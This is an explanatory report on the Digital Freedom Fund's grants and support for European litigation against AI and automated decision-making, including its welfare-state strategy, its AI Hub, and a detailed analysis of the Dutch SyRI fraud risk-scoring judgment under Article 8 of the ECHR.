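# The Digital Freedom Fund's work on litigation over artificial intelligence and automated decisions

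## What the Digital Freedom Fund is and how it supports court cases

The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) is a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam that pays for court cases about human rights and technology in Europe and helps the people bringing them plan together. It opened in October 2017. Campaign groups, lawyers and affected individuals bring the cases. DFF gives them money, advice and introductions to one another, but does not go to court itself. Its grants have funded disputes over surveillance, online censorship and the sale of personal data, as well as challenges to automated decision-making, in which computers make decisions about people with little or no human involvement.

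### Origins, funders and governance

The plan for such a fund came out of a 2016 meeting in Berlin, where the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, brought together digital rights organisations. People there wanted to put more effort into litigation. Soon after the fund opened, Nani Jansen Reventlow, a litigator and DFF's first director, told Legal Dialogue that she and her colleagues had spent months interviewing people in the field. Many of them wanted better coordination and more sharing of information. Government surveillance and data protection came up repeatedly in the interviews, while artificial intelligence and automated decisions were among the issues she expected to emerge later.

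DFF receives grants and passes on part of the money. Its *Funding* page lists the Open Society Foundations, Luminate, Luminate Projects, the Oak Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Limelight Foundation and the Media and Democracy Fund as current supporters. The European Union funded an earlier project. Luminate's page *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* lists commitments of about US$4 million, including money for Weaving Liberation, an initiative that DFF hosts. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant is $200,000 for the two years to August 2026.

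According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a Board of eight holds all formal decision-making power. Two co-directors, Nikita Kekana and Darrah Hassell, work in a team of nine, where the staff closest to the work make many of the decisions. The Fund and Weaving Liberation together spent EUR 1.87 million in 2025, down from EUR 2.16 million in 2024.

According to the *DFF Annual Report 2024*, the Digital Freedom Fund's grants cover cases in any of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, along with proceedings before European courts and the European Commission. The member states include countries outside the EU, such as Turkey, Serbia and the United Kingdom.

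### What makes a case strategic

DFF funds only strategic litigation. The Digital Freedom Fund's *About Us* page defines this as legal cases that meet three conditions:

- they affect more people than those directly involved;
- they bring about wider change in law, policy or society;
- they belong to a larger strategy or movement.

Taken literally, the second condition could be applied only after a case was over, so the grant criteria in the Digital Freedom Fund's *Grants overview* ask for the potential to bring about change. A courier who sues to recover a week's pay would probably not qualify, but might if the case tested whether an app may cut anyone's pay without a human reviewing the decision. A case does not have to succeed, either. Reventlow argued that a defeat can push legislators to act if a public campaign runs alongside the case.

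DFF also defines "litigation" broadly, as any proceeding in which an independent body can decide between at least two opposing parties, so a complaint to a data protection authority counts. DFF prefers proceedings that end in a binding decision, but will consider a complaint to an ombudsman or a United Nations treaty body if the applicant makes a strong case for it.

### The legal routes against automated decisions

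People who challenge automated decisions in Europe have mainly relied on data protection law, human rights law and equality law.

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs what organisations may do with information about people. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. People can complain to a national data protection authority, which can investigate and impose fines, or they can sue in a national court. A non-profit organisation can act on their behalf. Drivers for Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam to learn how the companies' software allocated work and set fares.

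The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) protects private life, among other rights, and binds states rather than companies. Individuals and organisations that claim to be victims of a violation must use the remedies in their own country before they can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. National courts can also apply the Convention, as a district court in The Hague did in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

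Equality law applies to companies as well as public bodies. It forbids indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A claimant therefore does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Victims can go to a national court or, in many countries, to an equality body, as three customers of the Dutch bank ING did.

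A single dispute can involve more than one of these routes. Where EU law applies, a national court can also refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets the GDPR in light of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter).

### From application to judgment

Applicants to the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) begin with a short eligibility check, which DFF used to call a concept note. According to DFF's *Application process* page, staff check only whether the project concerns digital rights litigation in an eligible region, usually within two working days. In the full application, applicants must explain what the case should achieve, why they have chosen a particular court or authority, how the affected communities will take part, and what they will do if they lose. A decision follows about three months after the deadline.

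Some applicants develop their applications at DFF's own events. Five of the applications submitted in July 2024 had gone through one of its litigation retreats. Applicants can also develop applications at the AI Hub, which DFF launched in 2025.

DFF offers two main kinds of grant. A pre-litigation research grant pays for establishing facts and legal arguments before a case starts, including gathering evidence, comparing possible courts and finding claimants. The applicant must already have a case in mind, and the money cannot pay for advocacy. A litigation track grant supports a case from the first court to the last appeal, and can cover lawyers, court fees, staff time, evidence and campaigning. Until 2020 DFF paid for one level of court at a time. At DFF's request, Wouter de Iongh's consultancy, ODS, evaluated the fund's first years. The evaluation, *An Important New Node in the Digital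 Rights Network* (de Iongh, 2020), reported complaints that applying took too much effort for the size of the grant, and suggested longer grants as one remedy.

Winning a judgment may not change much if nobody enforces it, so the Digital Freedom Fund has also paid for post-litigation work since 2024. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives examples such as helping affected people use a ruling and making sure that a defendant pays damages.

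One German project went through most of these stages. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a litigation organisation in Berlin, used a research grant in 2019 and 2020 to study how the authorities extracted data from asylum seekers' phones. It concluded that the practice violated privacy and did not yield useful results. In May 2020 three refugees sued the German state with GFF's support, and in June 2021 a Berlin court ruled that the search of an Afghan asylum seeker's phone was unlawful. This account comes from *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025), the Digital Freedom Fund's review of the grants it made up to the end of 2024.

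### Who chooses the cases

For most of DFF's history, two members of an outside Panel of Experts reviewed each application and DFF then decided which to fund. DFF began to hand over that decision in December 2024. In that round, a Community Peer Group of ten activists, lawyers and researchers considered all 22 applications for research grants and chose three (Ćurčić, Domínguez de Olazábal and colleagues, 2025, *Community-led decision making*).

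DFF then enlarged the group to 17. Thomas Vink, who runs DFF's grantmaking, reported in *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants* (2025) that the outside group made every decision in a round for the first time in November 2025. It chose 13 projects from 73 applications. The Board made the system permanent in March 2026 and still formally approves each grant.

Five members discussed the experience in *One year of community-led grant decision making* (Avramov, Luong and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers had favoured small or local organisations, while others looked for a clear path to a broad effect. Jill Toh, one of the five, raised the question of who has the staff and knowledge to write a "good" application. Conflicts of interest are also a risk, because several members work for organisations that DFF has funded, including the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland. According to DFF's *Community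 Peer Group* page, all members sign a conflict-of-interest policy and are paid for their time.

### The grants in figures

Between 2018 and 2024 DFF approved 125 grants worth about EUR 4.5 million. They went to 76 organisations and individuals for work in 29 countries.

| Type of grant | Period | Grants | Total (EUR) | Average (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-litigation research | from 2018 | 41 | 1,172,286 | 28,592 |
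| Litigation track | from 2020 | 57 | 2,494,082 | 43,756 |
| Single court instance | 2018–2020 | 21 | 781,010 | 37,191 |
| Emergency litigation | 2018–2019 | 5 | 30,986 | 6,197 |
| Post-litigation pilot | 2023 | 1 | 15,774 | 15,774 |

DFF approved 41% of the 303 full applications it received in those years. The approval rate fell from 68% in 2018–2020 to 27% in 2024 because applications grew much faster than the budget. In 2025 the rate was 18%.

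By November 2025, the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) had awarded more than EUR 5 million through nearly 150 grants to about 90 groups. The latest figures, from Vink (2026) in *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights*, are 164 grants worth EUR 5.5 million to more than 100 recipients. These include 16 grants totalling EUR 500,000 from the June 2026 round, which drew a record 86 applications.

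DFF's figures are not always consistent. Its annual report for 2025 lists 24 projects and EUR 725,000 in one place, and 26 projects and EUR 830,000 in another. The two rounds that year produced 11 and 13 grants, which add up to 24. Extra money for existing projects may explain the difference, since DFF included such payments in one of its totals for 2024.

None of these documents gives a separate total for cases about artificial intelligence or automated decisions, and the published lists of grants give only a rough idea. In the November 2025 round, three of the 13 descriptions mention AI or facial recognition. They concern Google's use of news reporting, the Hungarian police, and a technology company's use of personal data to train AI. The June 2026 round includes research into hidden automated decisions in Spanish social services and a case about police profiling in North Macedonia, though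 the one-line description of that case doesn't make clear whether software does the profiling. Some projects are also confidential, so any estimate of how much of the EUR 5.5 million went to AI cases would be a guess.

### A wider range of grantees

The types of groups that DFF funds have changed more than the size of its grants. In 2018–2020, about 60% of the money went to digital rights organisations, many of them specialists in privacy and data protection, and another 30% to broader human rights groups. Only four of the 44 grants that DFF counts for that period went to groups that focused specifically on a more oppressed community, such as children, women or gig economy drivers.

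By 2024 the balance had reversed, with groups representing marginalised communities, including Roma, migrants, prisoners, sex workers and workers, receiving 11 of that year's 25 grants and digital rights organisations receiving four. By DFF's count, the share going to groups in Britain and Germany fell from 49% in 2018–2020 to 18% in 2021–2024. *100 grants across 30 countries* (Vink and Regan, 2025) credits deliberate outreach, including the Digital Rights for All programme, which brought racial, social and economic justice groups into DFF's network.

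This matters for cases about automated decisions because a privacy organisation may notice an unlawful use of data, but a group that works with benefit claimants or couriers is more likely to know whom a system has harmed and who might be willing to sue. DFF now treats the shift as policy. *Our Strategic Framework for 2026–2030* sets two priorities, strategic litigation and moving power to the people whom digital harms affect most.

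### How DFF measures results

DFF counts the "outcomes" of the work it funds, which are meaningful changes in the relationships, practices, policies or actions of people or institutions. It does this because court cases take years and a count of victories would miss concessions that a government makes to avoid a hearing. DFF developed the method in 2019 with the evaluation consultant Patrick Regan. For each outcome, the grantee describes the change, explains how the funded work contributed and supplies evidence. DFF then assesses the claims with Regan's help and sorts the outcomes into three areas: law and policy, society, and the digital rights field.

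By December 2024 the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) had logged 221 outcomes, of which 179 met its evidence standard. Law and policy outcomes accounted for 12% in 2020 and 44% at the end of 2024. DFF attributes the low share in 2020 to how few of its cases had finished, which is plausible because courts work slowly. The 44% appears to cover all 179 accepted outcomes, not only those from 2024. If so, the share among outcomes logged after 2020 must have been higher than 44%.

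The tally can be misleading because a landmark judgment and a closer partnership between two charities can each count as one outcome. Results can also be reversed. In November 2023 a Slovak court found that the government had discriminated against a Romani girl who lacked the means to follow online lessons during the pandemic, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2024.

The reporting is also not fully independent, because grantees report to an organisation that may fund them again, and DFF has to persuade its own funders. Regan is an outside consultant, but he helped design the method and prepare the published analysis. Regan (2020), in *Tackling the Impact Measurement Challenge*, wrote that organisations could use anecdotal information but should also ask whether anyone had independently verified the evidence and whether the contribution they claimed was realistic. The standard has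 some effect, since about a fifth of the logged outcomes failed it.

Even a well-documented contribution does not show what would have happened without the grant. An established organisation might have found the money elsewhere, while a small one might have dropped the case. Grantees raised a similar problem at a workshop in June 2020, when they asked how to attribute a change to their own work if many others had pushed for it. DFF turned down 178 full applications between 2018 and 2024. Finding out how many of those cases went ahead anyway, and how they ended, would give at least a rough comparison, but the outcomes report does not include one.

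## Meetings, guides and plans for bringing AI cases

By 2019, digital rights groups in Europe were often debating artificial intelligence but taking few cases about it to court. It was a major topic at DFF's strategy meeting that year, which 48 organisations attended. Jansen Reventlow (2019) reported in *Lowering the threshold for strategic litigation on AI and human rights* that participants saw the matter as urgent and wanted to litigate, but that many struggled to identify suitable issues and entry points.

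Jansen Reventlow announced a meeting of litigators in Berlin, a report on its lessons and two guides. One guide would explain litigation to activists and technologists. A technologist might recognise software's role in a decision but not know what a court would need to see. The other guide would give lawyers in fields such as employment and immigration enough knowledge of AI to recognise a claim. When someone's benefits stop, for example, the letter may not mention any software, so the lawyer who takes the appeal sees an ordinary benefits dispute.

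### Meetings to find and develop cases

DFF had already tried to generate cases directly. In early 2019 it held an online session on AI in law enforcement, where fourteen litigators from across Europe worked on predictive policing and judges' use of algorithms. *Virtual Strategy Design Jam* (McCully, 2019) gave an American example of how hard such cases could be. A Wisconsin judge had rejected a plea deal and imposed a higher sentence, partly because of a score from COMPAS, a secret algorithm that predicts reoffending. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but wanted judges to be warned about the value of such scores.

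The fourteen litigators drafted six blueprints for cases, covering possible claimants, legal routes, evidence and remedies. Several blueprints relied on freedom of information law, which lets people request documents from public authorities and go to court if an authority refuses. Some participants wanted to turn the blueprints into real cases, but nine months later Jansen Reventlow wrote that the session's lively debate had not led to a corresponding number of lawsuits.

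DFF worked with the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation with more experience of the subject, on the Berlin meeting in November 2019. The institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) came out of a workshop on challenging governments' use of algorithms, and it held another in 2019. The two-day Berlin meeting brought in litigators from the United States, Europe and Latin America. According to Jansen Reventlow (2019), in *Litigating algorithms*, their cases ranged from misleading Google search results to a new algorithm that had cut people off from home care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The litigators found that their experiences were more similar than different, and they spent time criticising one another's ongoing cases. The meeting gave newcomers more access to people who had already argued such cases in court than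 the online session had.

DFF and AI Now planned to publish a joint survey of the cases in spring 2020, but it may never have appeared. When DFF described its next AI workshop in October 2020, it mentioned the Berlin meeting but no publication. DFF's *Our events* page does not list one either, though it links to a report from the October workshop.

That workshop was the international meeting that participants in Berlin had asked for. The pandemic moved it online and changed its subject to AI and COVID-19. Over three days, 30 people from around the world compared the apps, health trackers and other systems that governments had introduced (McCully, 2020, *Tackling AI in the Time of COVID*). Because many countries were adopting similar technology, a victory in one might help litigators in another.

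People often did not know that a government was using an automated system, or how, so the participants wrote a checklist of what litigators could ask for in freedom of information requests. A lawyer who knows only that an agency has bought some software can use such a list to ask for specific records, and the answers may reveal whether there is a case. Lawyers who had worked on the SyRI case, a challenge to British police use of facial recognition, and the Medicaid and COMPAS disputes also explained their tactics. On the last day the group discussed how to explain the effects of COVID technology to sceptical judges and how to stop governments from reusing it after the pandemic. They then applied what they had learned to the potential cases they had raised on the first day.

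### Atlas Lab

Aurum Linh, a technologist, and Jonathan McCully, DFF's legal adviser, turned the two guides into a website, Atlas Lab, which opened in January 2021. One part of the site explained how people build machine learning systems, which are software that learns patterns from data. Another explained how to bring a human rights case. The site also had a small database of court decisions involving both subjects. According to Mozilla, the non-profit whose fellowship supported the project, the articles covered topics such as data cleaning, legal strategy and building a body of evidence.

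Data cleaning shows why a lawyer might need this. Before developers train a system, they correct or remove records that look wrong or incomplete. If they discard incomplete records, and recent migrants' records are incomplete more often than other people's, the system may work badly for recent migrants. A lawyer who knows this can ask for the cleaning rules as well as the finished program.

Atlas Lab was closely tied to DFF but was not solely a DFF publication. Linh and McCully both worked on it through Mozilla fellowships. McCully (2021) wrote in *Atlas Lab* that DFF hosted Linh during the fellowship, while Mozilla described the project itself as hosted within DFF. Lawyers, technologists and activists tested a prototype at DFF's 2020 strategy meeting. Linh's later events with people affected by algorithms were separate from DFF.

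It is unclear whether the site is still online. In August 2026 the resources menu on the Digital Freedom Fund website did not list it. Neither Mozilla nor McCully said at the launch who would keep its database of court decisions up to date, so even if the site is still available, it might not reflect current law.

### The litigation strategy on the digital welfare state

Atlas Lab could help someone who had already noticed a possible case. DFF also wanted to help people decide which cases were worth bringing, so in August 2020 it published a litigation strategy for the digital welfare state, the use of digital systems to assess, pay or police social benefits. Cases in this area were still rare compared with those about mass surveillance or private companies.

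The Digital Freedom Fund wrote the strategy with De Argumentenfabriek, a Dutch consultancy, after discussions that began in early 2019. The 18 organisations it consulted included privacy groups, universities, journalists and the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity. The strategy has five themes, nine objectives and 30 sample goals. A selection appears here in shortened form.

| Theme | Objective | Sample goal |
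|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | 1. Strengthen the right to social protection | Challenge systems that mainly serve to cut budgets |
| Entitlement | 2. Make rightful access easier | Challenge compulsory online services with no real offline alternative |
| Human-centred technology | 3. Design and use technology around human needs | Challenge designs that limit case workers' independent judgment |
| Equality | 4. Protect people against discrimination | Challenge the use of data that stand in for ethnicity or gender |
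| Equality | 5. Protect vulnerable groups from surveillance, punishment and stigma | Challenge fraud systems that imply guilt without specific proof |
| Privacy and data protection | 6. Help people use their privacy and data rights | Prevent unjustified sharing and reuse of data |
| Privacy and data protection | 7. Make automated decisions as transparent as possible | Set precedents on the GDPR's definitions |
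| Privacy and data protection | 8. Make private companies publicly accountable | Make government purchasing more transparent |
| Redress | 9. Ensure redress for human rights violations | Make authorities tell people how to challenge an automated decision |

Objective 2 shows how a lawyer could use the strategy. Suppose an advice centre has three clients. One lost her housing benefit because a database recorded her income wrongly. Another cannot apply because the form is only online and he has no computer. The third received a computer-generated demand for repayment, and the agency told her to prove that she did not owe the money. All three cases fit the objective because its sample goals cover errors, compulsory online services and systems that shift the burden of proof onto claimants.

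To choose between them, the lawyer could use the strategy's general principles, which favour cases about fundamental flaws in the welfare system over technical failures. The wrong income record might be an isolated mistake that the agency could correct in a day. The online form and the repayment demands result from wider policies, so a ruling on either could help far more people. The lawyer would still need a client who was willing to carry on if the agency offered to settle.

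DFF did not rank the nine objectives or match them to particular laws and courts. That makes the strategy usable in many countries, but it leaves much of the legal work to the reader. A lawyer might be able to challenge the online form under equality law in one country but only under social security law in another.

A more specific goal under objective 7 is to obtain clear precedents on how the GDPR defines automated decision-making, to show either that the law applies broadly or that it needs reform. An agency could argue, for example, that Article 22 does not apply when an official approves whatever the software recommends, because the decision is then not solely automated. If a court rejected this argument, protection would extend to many more people; otherwise, campaigners could take the ruling to legislators as a concrete example of the need for reform.

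The strategy defines automated decision-making narrowly, as decisions made without any human involvement. A decision by a case worker who follows a risk score would fall outside this definition. DFF avoided this limit in many of the goals by referring to "digital systems", a wider term that includes identity checks, needs assessments and fraud detection.

### Blog posts and essays

DFF also used its blog to explain these issues and to let people involved in cases describe them. DFF's *A Litigation Strategy on the Digital Welfare State* (2020) links to six related posts. Merel Hendrickx and Tijmen Wisman wrote about the victory in the SyRI case, and Civio, a journalism organisation in Madrid, described its fight for algorithmic transparency in Spain. The other four are an explainer on the digital welfare state, an article on its human rights effects, an account of how the strategy developed,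 and a piece on AI and marginalised groups.

Other posts belong to longer series. A 2018 series on future threats to digital rights included an essay on algorithmic decisions. *Digital Rights are Charter Rights*, by Giannopoulou, Mazgal and colleagues, discusses the EU Charter. In 2026 Ekaterina Balueva and Anastasia Karagianni wrote a post on generative AI and gender-based violence.

The Digital Freedom Fund does not appear to have published a separate guide to Article 22 of the GDPR. The page headed "Article 22" on its website is about the right to social security and is part of a series that follows the numbering of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

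### Finding evidence that lawyers can use

Even with a good legal argument, litigants need facts about how a system works, and the company or agency that runs it usually holds them. In 2022 DFF held three events on this problem with Luminate; Reset, which also works on technology and democracy; and Aspiration, a non-profit that helps activists use technology. The events focused on large online platforms, but litigants face a similar difficulty with welfare agencies.

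The Digital Freedom Fund's *Evidence Gathering Report* describes a summit in April and two workshops in October. Lawyers lacked technical help and knowledge of how the platforms worked internally. Many collected evidence separately for each case, with no standard process that others could reuse. They could obtain records through freedom of information requests, but needed technologists to help set standards for handling data and for "data donations", in which users give researchers their own data. Internal company documents were especially useful. One participant had used some to tell regulators which companies to investigate, where to look and what to request.

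The technologists already had many of the tools they needed, but they lacked steady funding to maintain them and a trusted way to share their findings with lawyers. More than 30 people attended the second October workshop, and they were more interested in learning about existing projects than in building new ones.

DFF planned to produce shared rules for collecting, storing and exchanging evidence, publish a final research report and hold a closing workshop in May 2023. It is unclear how much of this it completed. The need for this work remained, since DFF returned to evidence gathering when it began supporting groups over a longer period.

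### The AI Hub

In June 2025 DFF launched the Artificial Intelligence and Digital Infrastructure Strategic Litigation Hub (AI Hub), a group of about 30 participants who develop cases together. Grantees, funders and past event participants had asked for continuous collaboration rather than one-off meetings. According to DFF's *Strategic Litigation Hubs* page, each hub meets online every month for two years.

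DFF launched the AI Hub in Marseille at a workshop on AI and the environment that it held with La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. *Mobilising in Marseille* (Giannopoulou and Kekana, 2025) reported that around 30 activists, litigators and researchers discussed data centres, climate misinformation and lawsuits meant to silence environmental activists. They also considered legal routes beyond data protection, including administrative law, constitutional law and new EU rules on online platforms and corporate supply chains.

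The AI Hub is open to groups from Europe, Africa and Latin America. Its members include AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, the Mexican digital rights group R3D and Oversight Lab Africa. Each works on a specific legal action.

The Digital Freedom Fund's *AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub* page divides the work into three phases:

- **Preparation:** setting goals, working with affected communities, choosing partners and a court, and gathering evidence.
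- **Litigation:** developing legal arguments, dealing with procedure, and using campaigns to support the case.
- **Enforcement:** making sure that a judgment takes effect and sharing what others can learn from it.

In October 2025 some of the members met for a three-day retreat in the German Alps. Each brought a case. The cases covered greenwashing, data centres, children's safety online and the use of AI to stifle protest, in countries including France, Hungary, Mexico and the Netherlands. Kekana and Giannopoulou (2025), in *Let's take AI to Court*, described how participants presented their cases and then worked on them in small groups. They used a set of questions to plan the litigation, campaigning, communications and what to do after a judgment, whereas the online session in 2019 had produced only initial blueprints.

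### Why preparation takes longer than planned

DFF first expected the preparation phase to take only a few months. By December 2025 the group had discussed the broader aims of its cases, which courts could hear them, whether those courts would accept them, and who had the legal right to sue. Kekana (2025), in *6 Insights from the AI Hub's First 6 Months*, reported that participants still needed more time. They had not yet begun discussing how to gather evidence, and DFF scheduled those discussions for 2026.

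These questions depend on one another, which may explain some of the delay. A group that wants to challenge a data centre might find that only nearby residents can sue. It would then have to earn their trust and might learn that they care more about water than carbon emissions, which would change the evidence it needs and perhaps the choice of court. Starting with a legal theory and looking for claimants afterwards would be quicker, but the case might have little to do with what the community wants.

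Kekana similarly argued that litigators should take up the concerns of the people affected rather than whatever the litigators consider most important. In some places, for example, the main complaint about data centres is that they displace people from their land, while in others it is that they compete with residents for electricity and water.

The slow start also affects the timetable. A two-year group that began in mid-2025 would finish in mid-2027, probably before many of its cases reach a final judgment. Unless DFF extends its support, members may have to enforce any judgments they win after the monthly meetings have ended.

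Kekana hoped that DFF would fund many of the AI Hub's cases but said it could not do so alone, and invited other foundations to contribute. DFF turns down most applications, so a well-prepared case could still fail for lack of funds.

### From individual decisions to data centres and AI workers

DFF's earlier work on AI mostly concerned decisions about individuals, such as whether someone receives a benefit or looks suspicious to the police. The AI Hub still covers discriminatory systems and surveillance, but DFF's newer *AI Hub* page also includes data centres, mining, manufacturing and labour rights throughout the supply chain. Kekana explained that digital rights groups had traditionally focused on how people use technology and paid less attention to where the infrastructure came from. Colleagues who worked on mining and manufacturing had changed that view, with cobalt mining in Congo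 as one example.

Two members' careers illustrate the change. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Participants of the AI & Digital Infrastructure Hub* page, Christiaan van Veen founded a research project on the digital welfare state at New York University in 2019 and now works on the environmental and social effects of producing digital technology. Thomas Le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in France, studies whether data protection law recognises the people who work on AI systems. In 2019 he helped reveal that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, was collecting recordings of users without their knowledge.

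This wider scope covers people whom a challenge to an automated decision would leave out. Someone who labels images for an AI company may have a claim about pay, working conditions or personal data, even with no dispute over the finished system. Villagers near a data centre may face a water shortage even if its computers never make a decision about them.

The AI Hub's breadth could, however, make it harder to build the detailed shared knowledge that DFF's 2020 welfare strategy was meant to encourage. Lawyers who are all challenging benefit algorithms can share legal arguments, expert witnesses and lists of documents to request. A greenwashing case and a claim about children's safety have less in common, so their lawyers may help each other mainly with planning and publicity.

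The early feedback is good but limited. In a survey that DFF reported in 2026, 80% of respondents said they had been in touch with other members outside the organised calls and events. Members also said they better understood the legal routes open to them. DFF did not say how many people answered, and its summary of the AI Hub's achievements does not say how many cases were filed. This is not necessarily a failure, since the group is still preparing its cases, but keeping members in frequent contact is much easier than bringing a lawsuit.

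DFF has nevertheless extended the model by launching a Digital Democracy Hub in February 2026, and it held a retreat for twelve of the hub's members that summer. Giannopoulou (2026) reported in *Defending digital democracy in courts and beyond!* that the members' cases included AI in public services, so more than one DFF group now covers that subject. Jef Ausloos, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, advised the members to decide why they wanted particular information before requesting access to data, and explained how they could use a refusal to their advantage.

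In August 2026 DFF was planning a gathering for members of both hubs. It also hopes to open a third hub, on children's rights online, by early 2027. DFF aims to fund the most promising legal strategies that members develop there, according to its *Children's Rights Online Hub* page.

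## Cases against risk scoring by governments and banks

Risk scoring gives people a number or category that predicts fraud, crime or other conduct, usually so that an agency or company can choose whom to check. DFF was funding a challenge to one such system, SyRI, before it published its strategy on the digital welfare state. The February 2020 judgment against SyRI sets out in detail how human rights law applies to risk scoring.

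### How SyRI worked

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) combined records that different public bodies held about the same people. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 categories of data that the law allowed. They included work, tax, property, housing, debts, benefits, pensions, fines and whether a person had health insurance. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and labour inspectors could ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run a project, which worked as follows:

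1. A foundation linked the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each warning sign, or indicator, earned points, and less common signs earned more. A total above a fixed threshold counted as a potential hit.
3. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to government analysts, who looked for errors and decided which people deserved investigation.
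4. The minister sent risk reports on those people to the participating bodies and kept the reports in a register for up to two years.

The government gave only a few examples of indicators. One was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Neither is illegal, so a high score was a reason to investigate rather than proof of fraud. The authorities did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Anyone could ask to see their entry in the register, but they would first have to suspect there was one. By the time of the hearing, the State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

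### The coalition that sued

The case began in March 2018. The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), two privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council representing benefit clients, and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them later that year. NJCM's Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP) led the coalition with one of the privacy groups, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten. Digital Freedom Fund's *The “SyRI” welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm* reports a DFF grant of EUR 60,990 for the first level of court.

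According to OpenGlobalRights, the case began as a fairly conventional privacy action, and the union FNV drew attention to how harshly the state treated people on benefits. The union campaigned in two poor Rotterdam neighbourhoods in the summer of 2019. That October, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty submitted a brief about surveillance and discrimination in such neighbourhoods. The account's writer ran a research project that helped prepare the brief, so he had an interest in its success, but the judges did discuss the argument about stigma.

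The court rejected the claims of the client council and the two writers as inadmissible. The other organisations could continue because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent. They therefore did not need a claimant whom SyRI had flagged. Such a person would have been hard to find because the authorities did not tell people they had been flagged.

### How the court applied Article 8

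Under Article 8 of the ECHR, any interference with private life must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the harm to private life.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about how seriously. The claimants described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning, while the State said it was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges could not check the State's description because the State would not disclose the risk model, saying that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. They also held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private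 life even if no investigation followed.

The judges did not decide whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to serve as a legal basis, because they had already found that it failed the necessity test.

The Hague District Court sided with the State on the aim of SyRI. The State put social security fraud at EUR 153 million and welfare fraud at between EUR 500 million and EUR 1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. They argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, but the court held that the State did not have to prove in advance that the system worked.

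The State lost on the fair balance test for several reasons. Nobody outside the government could verify the indicators or the model, so people could hardly contest risk reports about them. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not process. Each participating body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. A committee advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

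The judges drew on a principle from *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about police storage of DNA and fingerprints. Under this principle, a state that pioneers a new technology bears special responsibility for balancing its benefits against private life. The judges applied it even though the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer. This makes the ruling useful elsewhere, since few governments would claim in court that their fraud software is pioneering.

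### What the ruling left open

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding for the successful claimants and the people they represented. Because Privacy First, one of the claimants, represents all Dutch citizens, this covered nearly everyone the system could affect. The ruling was narrower in other respects:

- **Article 22.** The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision without meaningful human involvement. The judges agreed that its effect was significant, but did not decide whether the GDPR's restriction applied.
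- **Discrimination.** They saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on low social status or an immigration background. Without the model they could not tell whether it did.
- **Disclosure.** They refused to order the State to hand over the risk models, partly because the claimants could seek them in an administrative court.
- **Other risk profiles.** They left the general law on data sharing in place and said that risk profiling did not in itself violate Article 8.

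A government could therefore try again with less data, published indicators and an independent check. The Dutch government did not appeal. According to the Digital Freedom Fund, the employment agency and the tax service soon announced they would critically revise their fraud systems. In 2024, however, parliament approved a wider law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by opponents, on data sharing by partnerships of public and private bodies.

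The State also had to pay EUR 3,250.51, about a twentieth of DFF's grant, towards the claimants' costs. A Dutch group that wins such a case cannot expect the other side to refund most of what it spent.

### Proving discrimination when the system uses proxies

A risk model can disadvantage a protected group without using data on ethnicity or sex. Suppose a benefits agency adds points to single parents' risk scores. If four in five single parents are women, most people who receive the extra points will be women. The rule is then a proxy for sex, and a claimant can argue indirect discrimination. The agency would have to show that the rule served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

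The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was separate from SyRI, involved several such factors. Nadia Benaissa of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom describes it in the essay collection by Giannopoulou and colleagues. The tax administration wrongly accused many parents of fraud and demanded thousands of euros from them. Its risk model used nationality, which Benaissa says led it to target ethnic minorities. People who received larger benefits, who tended to have low incomes, were also more likely to come under suspicion. A poor parent from an ethnic minority could therefore come under suspicion for both reasons.

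Discrimination based on poverty is harder to challenge in court because the EU's equality directives cover sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not income. In the same collection, Raphaële Xenidis, a legal scholar at Sciences Po, suggests challenging socio-economic profiling on the grounds of "social origin" and "property", which Article 21 of the EU Charter includes in its open list of protected grounds. The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, but she argues that the GDPR can provide that link because it regulates the processing of personal data.

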